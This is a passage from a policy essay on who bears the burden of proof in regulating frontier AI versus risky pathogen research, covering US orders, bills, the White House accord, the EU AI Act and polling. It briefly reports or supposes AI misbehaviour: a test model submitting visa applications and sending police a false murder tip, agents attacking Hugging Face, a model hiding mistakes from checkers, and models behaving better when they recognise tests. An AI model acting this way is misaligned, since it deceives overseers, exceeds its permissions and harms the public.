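This process can start on little evidence. A project counts as having the potential for a dangerous result if relevant experts would expect that result with "a non-trivial likelihood". They need not think it probable, but a result that is technically possible and highly unlikely does not count. A scientist whose funded work turns out to meet the definition of banned research must stop immediately and tell the agency within 24 hours.

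Scientists also bear much of the risk of being wrong. The board may audit up to a quarter of scientists' statements that their work is not dangerous, and an institution can lose funding because a scientist failed to recognise a danger. Grant agreements must state that compliance is material to the government's decision to pay, for the purposes of the False Claims Act. Under that law, someone who knowingly lies to obtain federal money can owe three times the government's loss.

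These duties apply mainly to laboratories that take public money. The policy strongly encourages laboratories without federal funds to adopt similar procedures, but does not require it. Those laboratories must still follow other laws, including one that requires anyone who keeps certain dangerous pathogens to register with the government.

The new system was not yet operating when the policy came out. NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), a notice dated 28 July, gave agencies 120 days to issue guidance and 90 days to set up the board. Suspended projects have to wait for both the guidance and the board.

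### Freedom to release AI

The United States has never had a law that made AI companies prove a model safe before releasing it. The nearest thing was an executive order that President Joe Biden signed in October 2023, which made developers of the largest models report their safety tests to the government but did not make them get its permission before release.

Trump revoked Biden's order on his first day back in office. Three days later, on 23 January 2025, he signed *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence*, which made it national policy to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance". Officials had to identify anything agencies had done under Biden's order that was or might be inconsistent with this policy, and then suspend, revise or rescind it. The burden of proof therefore fell on those who wanted to keep existing safety measures, since an official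 who wanted to remove one needed to show only that it might conflict with the policy.

In December 2025 Trump signed a second order, which told the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court and the Commerce Department to list the most burdensome ones. States with listed laws could lose some federal broadband money. A president cannot repeal a state law, so it stays in force until a court strikes it down or Congress overrides it. In court, the federal government has to prove that the law is unlawful, for example because it interferes with trade between states, and the judge does not have to decide whether AI is dangerous.

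Mills (2026) reports in *US AI Security Laws Take Center Stage in 2026* that a June 2026 order invited developers to work with federal agencies on national security tests but explicitly ruled out compulsory licences before release. The administration's practice is stricter than its written rules. VandeHei reported that it has rejected or pulled back several models, and Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) write in *The strongest AI bills yet* that a bill requiring approval before release would in effect formalise what the administration already does. No published rule governs this practice, so outsiders cannot tell how much evidence the government needs to hold back a model, or how much a company needs to get it released.

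California's SB 53, in force since 1 January 2026, is one of the state laws that survive. It makes large developers publish a plan for assessing and reducing catastrophic risks, meaning "foreseeable and material" risks that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than a billion dollars of damage, in a single incident. Before releasing a new model, they must publish a summary of their risk assessment. They have 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state, or 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The state can seek up to a million dollars for each violation, but it has to prove the violation. Developers don't need an official's approval to release a model.

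The White House accord of September 2026 asks for more checking but has less legal force. According to Mascellino, it has four layers. Companies monitor their models' abilities and alignment during training and use, an internal team checks that the controls work, an outside auditor checks the controls again, and an independent committee of the board oversees all three. The companies produce the evidence, hire the auditor and decide what to do about the findings. Trump said that the accord was morally binding and that the companies should police themselves. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that Amodei told reporters the accord was only "a start", while Sacks praised the companies for accepting responsibility.

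Each of the six companies in the accord is now due to form its internal team, hire an auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls by 31 December 2026, according to Stan (2026) in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*. Minimum internal standards are due a month later, when each company also aims to hold a board committee meeting to review compliance. The promises remain voluntary, and the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

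### Proposals to change the default

Several bills in Congress would give the government more power. Members of both parties introduced one of them, the FRONTIER Act, in the House in July 2026. It would apply to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. According to *The FRONTIER Act Explained* (Restrepo, 2026), the original version would require large developers to publish a risk plan and report incidents. The very largest would also have to hire outside verifiers with a federal licence, so a company could not choose just any friendly auditor.

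Representative Lori Trahan has since revised the bill. Hashim and colleagues report that the new version would let the government block dangerous models, though it sets no binding federal safety standards. Release would remain the default. Jay Obernolte, Trahan's Republican partner on the first version, has not formally joined the second.

Two newer proposals go further. Under the SAFE AI Act, a draft from two Democrats and a Republican, government evaluators inside the companies would test models before the companies used them, even internally. Models would have to meet government standards, and the regulator could limit how fast their abilities grew. Most of these measures would start only after 18 months, although the Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders to halt a model almost immediately. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require a licence for each advanced model. It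 comes closest to the rules on pathogens because a developer could not release a model until it had persuaded the licensing authority to approve it.

Senators from both parties have also been negotiating a bill. In September, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) relayed a Reuters report that the bill would give developers a duty to design their products to prevent catastrophic risks. Under the bill, the government could block models it judged unsafe, and a company that disagreed could go to federal court.

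The bill that Anthropic circulated in Congress in October reversed the last part. Politico published the confidential text on 16 October. Under the bill, the government could block a model only by showing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*. Evaluators would not need a licence, and the bill would override some state laws. Safety advocates called it weaker than the main bill before Congress. Anthropic said the wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and that it would rewrite it.

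Amodei published five principles for legislation in November. Those on risk assessments, audits and embedded evaluators would mainly make developers produce evidence or let outsiders collect it. His speed limit on self-improvement would change the default, because a company would have to stay below it even if nobody had shown that its next model was dangerous. Amodei calls the principles an early outline. They are much more demanding than the October draft, at least on self-improvement.

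None of these proposals was law in early December 2026. The current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and any bill that has not passed by then would have to be reintroduced.

### Duties on developers in Europe

The European Union's AI Act puts more of the burden on companies. It presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk, meaning possible large-scale harm across the EU, if its developer used more than 10²⁵ operations to train it. The developer must notify the European Commission and may argue that the model does not pose such a risk, but must support the argument. If the Commission rejects it, the model keeps its status. The developer of a model with this status must test it, assess and reduce its risks, protect it from theft and report serious incidents.

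But the Act does not make the company wait for permission to release such a model. The Commission can demand information, fine the company up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, and restrict or withdraw the model, but it must take the initiative and give reasons. Release is therefore the default in Europe too, though the developer must collect evidence about risk from the beginning and, to avoid the strictest category, must show that its model does not belong there.

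Concern about competitiveness has delayed other parts of the Act more than the duties on general-purpose models. Those duties have applied since August 2025, and the Commission's powers to enforce them were due to start a year later. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing the rules on high-risk uses of AI, such as hiring and credit scoring, as part of a wider plan to reduce burdens on business. It also proposed the delay because the technical standards that companies were supposed to follow were late, which made it harder to know how to comply. In May 2026 negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states agreed to delay the rules by 16 months, to December 2027, for most of these uses, and by a year for AI built into products such as medical devices.

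### The rules compared

| Rule | Default | Who produces evidence | How strong it must be | Who decides | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 pathogen framework | No funding | Scientist and institution | Benefits justify risks, and no safer method would do | Funding agency, after an HHS review | Replaced |
| 2024 pathogen policy | No funding for the riskiest work | Scientist and institution | Similar tests, for more pathogens | Funding agency, after a federal review | Replaced |
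| 2026 pathogen policy | No funding if a banned result has a non-trivial likelihood | Scientist and institution | Enough to show that the work is not of the banned kind | Funding agency, after an independent review | In force, with guidance and the review board due in the autumn |
| January 2025 AI order | Development goes ahead | Officials reviewing earlier safety measures | The measure may hinder American dominance | White House advisers and agency heads | In force |
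| December 2025 AI order | State laws stand until a court or Congress acts | Justice Department | The state law is unlawful | Courts | In force |
| California's SB 53 | Release | Developer reports, and the state proves violations | Developer must assess foreseeable and material risks | Developer on release, courts on penalties | In force |
| White House accord | Release | Company and the auditor it hires | No common standard yet | Company and its board | Voluntary, with first deadlines on 31 December |
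| FRONTIER Act, revised | Release, unless the government blocks it | Developer and outside verifiers | No binding safety standard | Commerce Department | Bill |
| Anthropic's October draft | Release | Government | Imminent catastrophic risk | Court | Leaked draft, under revision |
| Amodei's November principles | Development within a speed limit | Developer, auditors and embedded evaluators | For legislators to set | For legislators to set | Outline |
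| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | Release, with duties attached | Developer | Substantiated reasons to escape the systemic-risk category | European Commission | In force |

The pathogen rules and the AI rules differ most in who has to make a convincing case. Scientists must make one to get federal money for pathogen research, whereas in AI the regulator must make one to stop a model. The rules differ less in who has to gather the evidence, because several AI rules also require the developer to collect it.

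### How the strategic argument moves the burden

Trump's December 2025 order shows how competition with other countries can make speed the default. It describes a race with adversaries for supremacy in AI and concludes that American companies must be "free to innovate without cumbersome regulation". If the country is in a race, delay is a disadvantage even before anyone has examined a particular rule, so whoever proposes the rule has to justify it, while a company that wants to go faster doesn't have to justify anything. Companies could already release models without permission. The order gave them a national reason to keep that freedom and directed federal lawyers to act against states that wanted to limit it.

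In an ordinary safety dispute, a regulator has to show that a product could cause harm and that the rule would help. If national leadership is at stake, the regulator also has to show that the country would keep its lead. When Obernolte introduced the FRONTIER Act, he said that it would protect Americans from catastrophic risk and "ensure the United States remains the global leader in AI", according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). Trump likewise wanted the Super Intelligence Force, the task force he set up to oversee AI companies, to ensure that America "continues to lead the World", as ABC News' *President Donald Trump announces creation of 'Super Intelligence Force' AI task force* (2026) reported.

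A regulator has a harder case to make if it must show both that a rule would prevent serious harm and that the country would keep its lead. Suppose each claim has a 70% chance of being true, independently of the other. A regulator that has to show only that the rule is more likely than not to prevent harm succeeds. If it has to show that both claims are more likely than not to be true together, it fails because the chance is 49%, even though the evidence about harm is the same. A developer would face the same difficulty if it had to show both that a model was safe and that the country needed it soon.

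The regulator may also have to show that the harm is imminent rather than just plausible. Anthropic's October draft is the clearest example of this requirement. In an invented case, a company wants to release a model next week, and tests suggest that the model sometimes hides its mistakes from the people checking its work. Experts put the chance that it will cause a catastrophe within two years at 3%. If the 2026 pathogen standard applied to AI, 3% would probably count as a non-trivial likelihood, and the company would have to stop for a review. Under SB 53 the company would have to publish a summary of its risk assessment but could release the model. Under the accord an auditor might warn the board. Under Anthropic's draft the government would have to persuade a judge that a 3% chance over two years was imminent, and it would probably lose.

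Part of this difference is reasonable, because a duty to publish a summary burdens a company much less than a ban does, so it can rest on weaker evidence. But under the pathogen policy, weak evidence is also enough to stop work. The higher standard in AI appears in one company's draft and is not yet an established trend. The December bills would let the government act on weaker evidence. Under the SAFE AI Act, for example, the Commerce Secretary could block a model that seemed unacceptably dangerous without first proving to a court that a disaster was close.

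To show that a rule would leave the US lead intact, a regulator needs to know how large the lead is and what China would do. Much of the evidence on both is secret or speculative. Chinese companies do not announce unfinished models, and intelligence agencies do not publish what they know about them. Estimates of the lead in 2026 ranged from about 90 days to nine months.

An opponent of regulation can argue that the country has no room to slow down if its lead is short, and cannot be sure that slowing down is safe if nobody knows how long the lead is. The party with the burden of proof loses in both cases, unless someone with access to intelligence helps it. The Super Intelligence Force, whose chairman is also the director of national intelligence, could in principle do so. The 2026 pathogen policy provides for such help directly, by requiring that intelligence and defence agencies have a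 chance to share what they know with the review board. A member of the public who wants to challenge a claim about China has no comparable way to see the evidence.

### What else put the burden there

Much of the difference between biology and AI comes from who funds the work and has nothing to do with China. Grant applicants in any field already have to persuade a funder, so adding a safety test to the application changes little about who bears the burden of proof. To stop a privately funded AI company, the government needs a law or a contract, and it has to justify using either.

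American practice also varies between products. A company must prove that a new drug is safe and effective before selling it. A carmaker certifies its own cars, and the government has to show a defect before it can order a recall. For a long time, the government also had to prove its case before restricting a chemical. In 1989, after ten years of work, the Environmental Protection Agency banned most asbestos products. Two years later a court threw out most of the ban, partly because the agency had not shown that milder measures would fail. Foreign rivalry did not cause that outcome, and AI companies would probably have been free to release models without approval even if China had no AI industry.

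The word "imminent" also has an ordinary legal source. American judges usually require evidence that serious and irreparable harm is likely before they order someone to stop doing something while a case continues. A lawyer drafting a power to block models through the courts might choose a demanding standard out of habit. Anthropic would also benefit commercially from such a standard, so its draft is weak evidence that concern about China made the standard stricter.

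The campaign against state laws also has a domestic explanation. A company that sells the same model everywhere would prefer to follow one law instead of fifty. Londono (2026), in *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain*, an article for the libertarian Cato Institute, argues for a single federal statute because a patchwork of state rules is costly and confusing, which would be true even without a rival abroad. Politics also influenced the January 2025 order, which demanded AI free from "ideological bias" as well. Robles (2026), in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*, describes an administration that prefers working with AI companies to regulating them. Many politicians have the same preference in other industries.

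The strategic argument probably did most to preserve the existing default and to remove duties that had begun to shift it. Biden's reporting rule is the best example, because the stated aim of the order that led officials to dismantle what remained of his programme was American dominance. In Europe the motive was weaker and more ordinary. Governments wanted to reduce firms' paperwork and help them catch up, and they delayed some duties without abolishing them.

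### How incidents have moved it back

Accidents have pushed the burden of proof towards developers again. In early October 2026, Anthropic told the government that one of its test models had submitted 20 visa applications through the State Department's public website. Philadelphia police said that an Anthropic model had also sent them a false tip about a murder. The leaders of the Super Intelligence Force responded that all AI companies must report such incidents immediately and repair the harm, and said this was "not optional" (Curi, Caputo and Fried, 2026, *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate*). But they named no penalty for failing to report.

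They also gave national security as a reason for the duty. They said America would lead the world, but innovation would "never be an excuse for compromising national security". A few days later the task force adopted its charter, which gave it 120 days, until February 2027, to settle how the government should handle AI. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reports that at its first meeting the task force commissioned a study of AI's risks and did not discuss new laws or rules.

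The June ban on two Anthropic models went further than any of this. Mills reports that the Commerce Department told the company it would need an export licence for them, the first time the United States had applied export controls directly to a model's weights. Under a licence requirement, export is refused unless the company persuades the government to allow it. The same administration had ruled out compulsory licences for releasing a model, but it made a company prove its case when it feared what foreigners might do with the company's product.

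## Whether the shift in the burden of proof is justified

Nobody knows enough about the dangers of frontier AI, or the value of leading in it, to avoid mistakes. If regulators bear the burden of proof, some dangerous models will be released, whereas if developers bear it, some harmless ones will be released late or not at all. Supporters of the strategic-advantage argument add that every harmless model a country holds back helps its rival catch up.

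### The case for making regulators prove danger

A country that falls behind may not recover. An essay from the Hoover Institution cites nineteenth-century China, which resisted railways and factories because it feared social upheaval. Within decades, stronger countries had defeated it and taken some of its territory. China eventually recovered, but too late for the people who lived through the losses. Still, the example is better evidence about adopting technology than about developing it at the frontier. China was slow to accept machines that other countries had already built, whereas a safety rule for new AI models leaves existing ones in use.

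It is also unproved that AI will cause a catastrophe. The agents that attacked Hugging Face did little damage, and the most severe predictions concern systems that do not exist yet. A government that holds back useful products because of such predictions deprives people of their benefits to prevent a harm that might never happen.

A duty to prove safety could also forbid everything. To be 95% confident that a model causes a serious accident in fewer than one in a thousand uses, testers need about 3,000 trials without an accident. For one in a million, they need about three million, and the trials have to resemble real use. A model that behaves better when it recognises a test could pass all of them. No company could prove that its model would never contribute to a catastrophe, so a law that required this would amount to a ban. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein argued more broadly in *Laws of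 Fear* (2005) that a strict duty to avoid every possible harm would forbid regulation as well, because regulation has risks of its own.

### The case for making developers prove safety

Developers hold most of the evidence, including the training data, the results of internal tests and the records of what went wrong. A company that needs evidence of a model's safety before releasing it has a reason to gather that evidence, while a company that can release the model unless somebody else proves a danger has a reason not to look very hard. This argument applies only to facts about the model. An AI company has no special knowledge of what terrorists are planning, and intelligence agencies probably know more than it does about China.

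Developers also create the risk and profit from it, but would bear only part of the loss. Suppose a company worth $1 trillion takes a 1% chance of causing $10 trillion of damage. The expected damage is $100 billion. But shareholders can lose no more than the company is worth, so their expected loss is at most $10 billion, and a profit of $20 billion would make the risk worth taking for them.

The people exposed to the risk have not agreed to it. Congress has the authority to accept a danger for Americans but not for Brazilians. An opponent can reply that nobody has agreed to live under Chinese domination either.

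Developers who bore the burden of proof would need good evidence that the risk is small enough, but would not have to prove that nothing could go wrong. Regulators already approve drugs and aircraft on this basis, even though they sometimes kill people. If regulators bore the burden instead, the standard could be just as moderate. For example, they might have to show only that serious harm is reasonably likely. A very high standard would in effect ban new models if developers bore the burden, or new rules if regulators did.

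### Why precaution does not settle the matter

Both sides appeal to precaution. People who want to slow down fear losing control of AI, while people who want to keep going fear defeat by a rival.

Avoiding the choice with the worst possible result, which is one form of precaution, does not settle whether a country should hold back. The worst result of proceeding is an AI catastrophe, and the worst result of holding back is the same if a rival continues, because the rival could cause it. The government still has to weigh the added risk of proceeding against the value of a lead, and precaution provides no method for doing so.

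Precaution is more useful when a mistaken delay is easier to undo than a mistaken release. A regulator can end a six-week delay if the model turns out to be harmless, but nobody can recall the weights of a dangerous model once a company has published them. This is a good reason for short delays before an irreversible step, but a much weaker reason for a halt of several years, which might put a country too far behind to catch up.

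### How far to trust claims about a rival

Much of the evidence about a rival is secret, so the public has to rely on officials and companies. Between 1957 and 1961, American officials overestimated the Soviet missile force. In October 1957 the Soviet Union launched the first satellite, Sputnik, on a rocket designed to carry a nuclear warhead to another continent. That December, US intelligence agencies predicted that the Soviets would have up to 10 such missiles ready for use by mid-1959. In August 1958 they thought the Soviets could have 100 in 1960 and perhaps 500 by 1961 or 1962. Senator John F. Kennedy warned of a "missile gap" and campaigned on it for president in 1960.

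In June 1961, US intelligence agencies estimated that the Soviet Union had 50 to 100 missile launchers. By September, photographs from the first spy satellites had persuaded them that there were only 10 to 25. The Soviet Union had about four missiles ready for use, while the United States had several dozen.

The estimate of 500 missiles described what Soviet industry could build, but politicians treated it as a forecast. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, encouraged the mistake by boasting about his missiles. The US Air Force, which stood to receive more missiles, gave higher estimates than the Army and Navy. Anyone who infers China's progress in AI from its factories or its ambitions could make a similar mistake.

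An early claim about Chinese AI also seems to have been exaggerated. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* relays a report that Altman told US intelligence officials in 2017 that China had begun an "AGI Manhattan Project", a vast programme to build human-level AI. He said OpenAI needed billions of dollars in government money to keep up. One official later concluded that the claim was "just being used as a sales pitch".

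But American officials have underestimated rivals too. On 20 September 1949, three weeks after the Soviet Union tested an atomic bomb, the CIA wrote that the Soviets would probably have one by mid-1953 and could not have one before mid-1950. In 1965 the defence secretary, Robert McNamara, said that Soviet leaders had stopped trying to match the number of American missiles. By about 1970 the Soviet Union had more long-range land-based missiles than the United States.

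A government that assumed every warning about a rival was exaggerated would sometimes be badly surprised. It would do better to ask what each warning is based on and what evidence would change it. Satellite photographs corrected the missile estimate within months, but they can't show whether a rival has a better algorithm.

### Who gains from the China argument

Abiri argues that deregulating AI for national security makes sense only if three assumptions are true: a burst of speed produces a lasting lead, the rules slow companies down enough to matter, and reaching the frontier first adds more to security than lightly governed AI takes away. Abiri thinks all three are false, and that people keep believing them because companies want freedom from oversight and politicians want a simple story.

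The strongest evidence is on how quickly leads disappear. In a ranking based on users' preferences, the best American model's lead over the best Chinese one fell from 9.3% in January 2024 to 1.7% in February 2025. On MMLU, a test of general knowledge, the gap fell from 17.5 percentage points to 0.3 in a year. Both gaps narrowed even though private investment in AI in 2024 was almost 12 times as high in the United States as in China. The narrowing probably exaggerates how fast China caught up, since scores bunch together as models approach the maximum.

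Abiri's evidence that rules barely slow companies down is weaker. Much of the research on regulation and innovation concerns environmental rules, which seem to have had little effect on competitiveness. That finding may not apply to AI, because a model may be out of date in months, while a carmaker can sell a design for years. Abiri also argues that a country without safeguards spreads dangerous abilities, including help with biological weapons, to the enemies it wants to stay ahead of.

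Someone who had to prove all three assumptions would face the same difficulty as a regulator who had to prove two claims. If each assumption independently has a 70% chance of being true, the chance that all three are true is 34%. Each side therefore has a reason to want the other to bear the burden of proof.

Companies have used the China argument against regulation. In 2024 the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz paid for a website against SB 1047, a California bill that would have required safety tests before release. Transformer reports that the site warned the bill would "let China take the lead on AI". Meta spent more than $85 million on the American Edge Project, a group whose advertisements called AI regulation "pro-China legislation", according to Responsible Statecraft's *Forget regs, AI CEOs got a need for speed to 'beat China'*. In its 2025 comments on the federal AI plan, OpenAI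 mentioned China more than 30 times and used it to support every proposal, including looser copyright rules for training data.

Technology companies used the argument before most people had heard of frontier AI. According to the AI Now Institute, which is critical of the industry, Mark Zuckerberg took notes to a 2018 congressional hearing that included the claim that breaking up Facebook would strengthen Chinese companies. In 2021 twelve former security officials warned in a letter that antitrust bills would hurt the United States in its competition with China. *Politico* found that all twelve had ties to organisations funded by or linked to large technology companies.

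Companies use the same argument against antitrust, privacy, copyright and safety rules, probably without working out how much each rule would help China. They also use it to support opposite policies. Nvidia argues that America wins by selling its technology to the world, while Anthropic argues that America must keep advanced chips from China. The argument may still be right even if it serves the companies' interests. Their lobbying also doesn't prove that the argument persuades policymakers. When California's governor vetoed SB 1047, his stated objection was that the bill singled out large and expensive models without considering how risky their uses were.

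Critics make the opposite charge against companies that call for a slowdown. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, accepts that Amodei is sincere but argues that all his proposals benefit Anthropic, which was leading the race and preparing to sell shares. The proposals would require competitors to do testing and auditing that Anthropic already does. Karpf also doubts that embedded evaluators would stay independent, because if they earned a fifth as much as the employees around them, they would eventually apply for jobs at the company. He wants the government to enforce the rules.

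Whether regulation protects the leader depends on the rule. A rule that imposes a fixed cost favours large companies. At Alexander's figure of $25 million, testing adds 0.1% to the price of a $25 billion training run but 25% to that of a $100 million one, unless the rule exempts smaller developers. Under a limit on how fast models may improve, however, competitors below the limit can keep catching up. Amodei's proposed speed limit could therefore reduce Anthropic's lead, which makes the proposal harder to explain as self-interest than his proposal for compulsory audits.

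### What the public accepts

If developers should bear the burden of proof partly because people have not consented to the risk, then what people say they would accept matters. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports a survey of 2,140 American adults in late September 2026, in which 64% said AI was developing too fast, including majorities of Democrats and Republicans, and 8% said too slowly. *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (Navigator Research, 2026) reports that 66% wanted more regulation and 12% wanted less. *Will AI harm humans?* (CBS News) reports that Americans want to slow AI down but not stop it.

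Many Americans also care about competition with China, but more care about keeping AI under human control. In the same September survey, about eight in ten said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and slightly under half said the same of competing with China (Ortutay and Sanders, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*, 2026). Pew Research Center's *What Americans think about the global AI race* (2026) found that 43% of 3,488 adults thought it extremely or very important that the United States lead in AI. RAND's *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* (2025) reports a higher figure, 72% of 2,000 people, but that includes everyone who rated the importance of American leadership at six or more out of ten.

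When pollsters ask people to choose between safety and speed, the answers depend on how they describe the choice:

- Balara (2025), in *Voters say go slow on AI development*, reports that eight in ten voters preferred careful development to manage risks, and two in ten preferred rapid development to stay ahead of countries like China.
- Gallup found large majorities in both parties for keeping safety rules even if AI developed more slowly, while 9% of adults put speed first.
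- A survey of 2,702 registered voters in April 2026 said explicitly that the lead might go to China. A majority still preferred stricter rules, according to Swartz, in *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)*.
- A *Politico* poll in September 2026 asked whether it was acceptable to slow down and perhaps fall behind to reduce the danger. Respondents were split, although 63% saw a real possibility that AI could destroy humanity, according to Goddard (2026), in *China Fears Drive Polarization On AI Regulations*.

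The *Politico* question comes closest to asking about unilateral restraint, and it drew the least agreement. People may accept a safety rule that could mean losing the lead but hesitate over a general slowdown. They may also underestimate what they would be giving up if they believe China already leads. Pew Research Center found that 36% of Americans thought China was ahead in AI, while 12% thought the United States was.

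In 2018, GovAI surveyed 2,000 American adults to test whether talk of a race changes people's minds, using a method described in its *AI policy and U.S.-China relations*. Everyone read that an AI arms race with China was beginning. Some then read an article arguing that the United States should invest heavily to stay ahead, and others read one of two articles warning that the race could cause a catastrophic war. The article about staying ahead had little effect, as did the warning that appealed to common humanity. The other warning reduced agreement with more spending on military AI by 27%.

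The article about staying ahead may have had little effect because all participants, including the comparison group, had already read about an arms race. The experiment's questions also covered military spending and cooperation with China, which are different from safety rules.

America's New Majority Project, a conservative polling group, found a larger effect. It asked people about AI policy before and after they considered the threat of China leading in AI. Support for developing AI as quickly as possible rose by 14 points to 33%, while 50% still preferred limits. The threat may have persuaded some people, but others may have changed their answers because they could guess what the pollsters were looking for.

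Together, the polls are good evidence that most Americans have not accepted the current pace of AI development. They do not help much in judging any particular rule, because hardly any respondents could know how much that rule would delay a model or how much danger it would prevent.

### What each side could show

A legislator could ask each side to answer specific questions. Someone who opposes a rule on grounds of national advantage would state:

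1. which advantage the country would lose
2. over which rival
3. how long the advantage would last without the rule
4. how much of it the rule would cost.

Someone who proposes the rule would state:

1. which harm it is meant to prevent
2. how likely that harm is without the rule
3. how far the rule would reduce the chance.

The earlier example was a rule requiring six weeks of outside testing before each release, with training allowed to continue. An opponent might say that the United States can find flaws in software nine months before China can. The rule would take away little of that advantage if the government and the companies that maintain important software could use the model during the tests, because keeping the advantage does not require selling the model to everyone. If the advantage is in sales, six weeks is about a sixth of a nine-month lead.

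The regulator might say that criminals could use the model to attack power stations. Suppose the chance of a catastrophic attack is 2% without the rule and 1% with it, because the tests catch half of the dangerous models in time to fix them. If a catastrophe again counts as a loss of 1000, the rule avoids an expected loss of 10. If the whole lead is worth 30, losing a sixth of it is a loss of 5, and the delay to ordinary benefits might add 1. The rule is worth having on these figures because it avoids an expected loss of 10 and causes a loss of about 6.

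These numbers are all invented, but varying them shows which facts would change the decision. If the lead were only three months, six weeks of testing would use up half of it, and the rule would cause a loss of 16 to prevent a loss of 10. A three-week test that worked as well would cause a loss of only about 8, so testing would again be justified. If the tests caught only a fifth of the dangerous models, they would prevent a loss of only 4, and six weeks of testing would not be justified even with the nine-month lead. The tests would also prevent less loss if attackers could soon get an equally capable Chinese model.

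Often neither side will have good figures, and the law will still need a default. The law could hold every highly capable model for six weeks, then let the developer release it unless evaluators have found a danger that the law specifies. The developer would have to wait even if nobody had proved a danger, but after six weeks the burden of proof would pass to the regulator. This would limit how much of its lead a country could lose through a mistaken delay, but it would let through any danger that took longer than six weeks to find.
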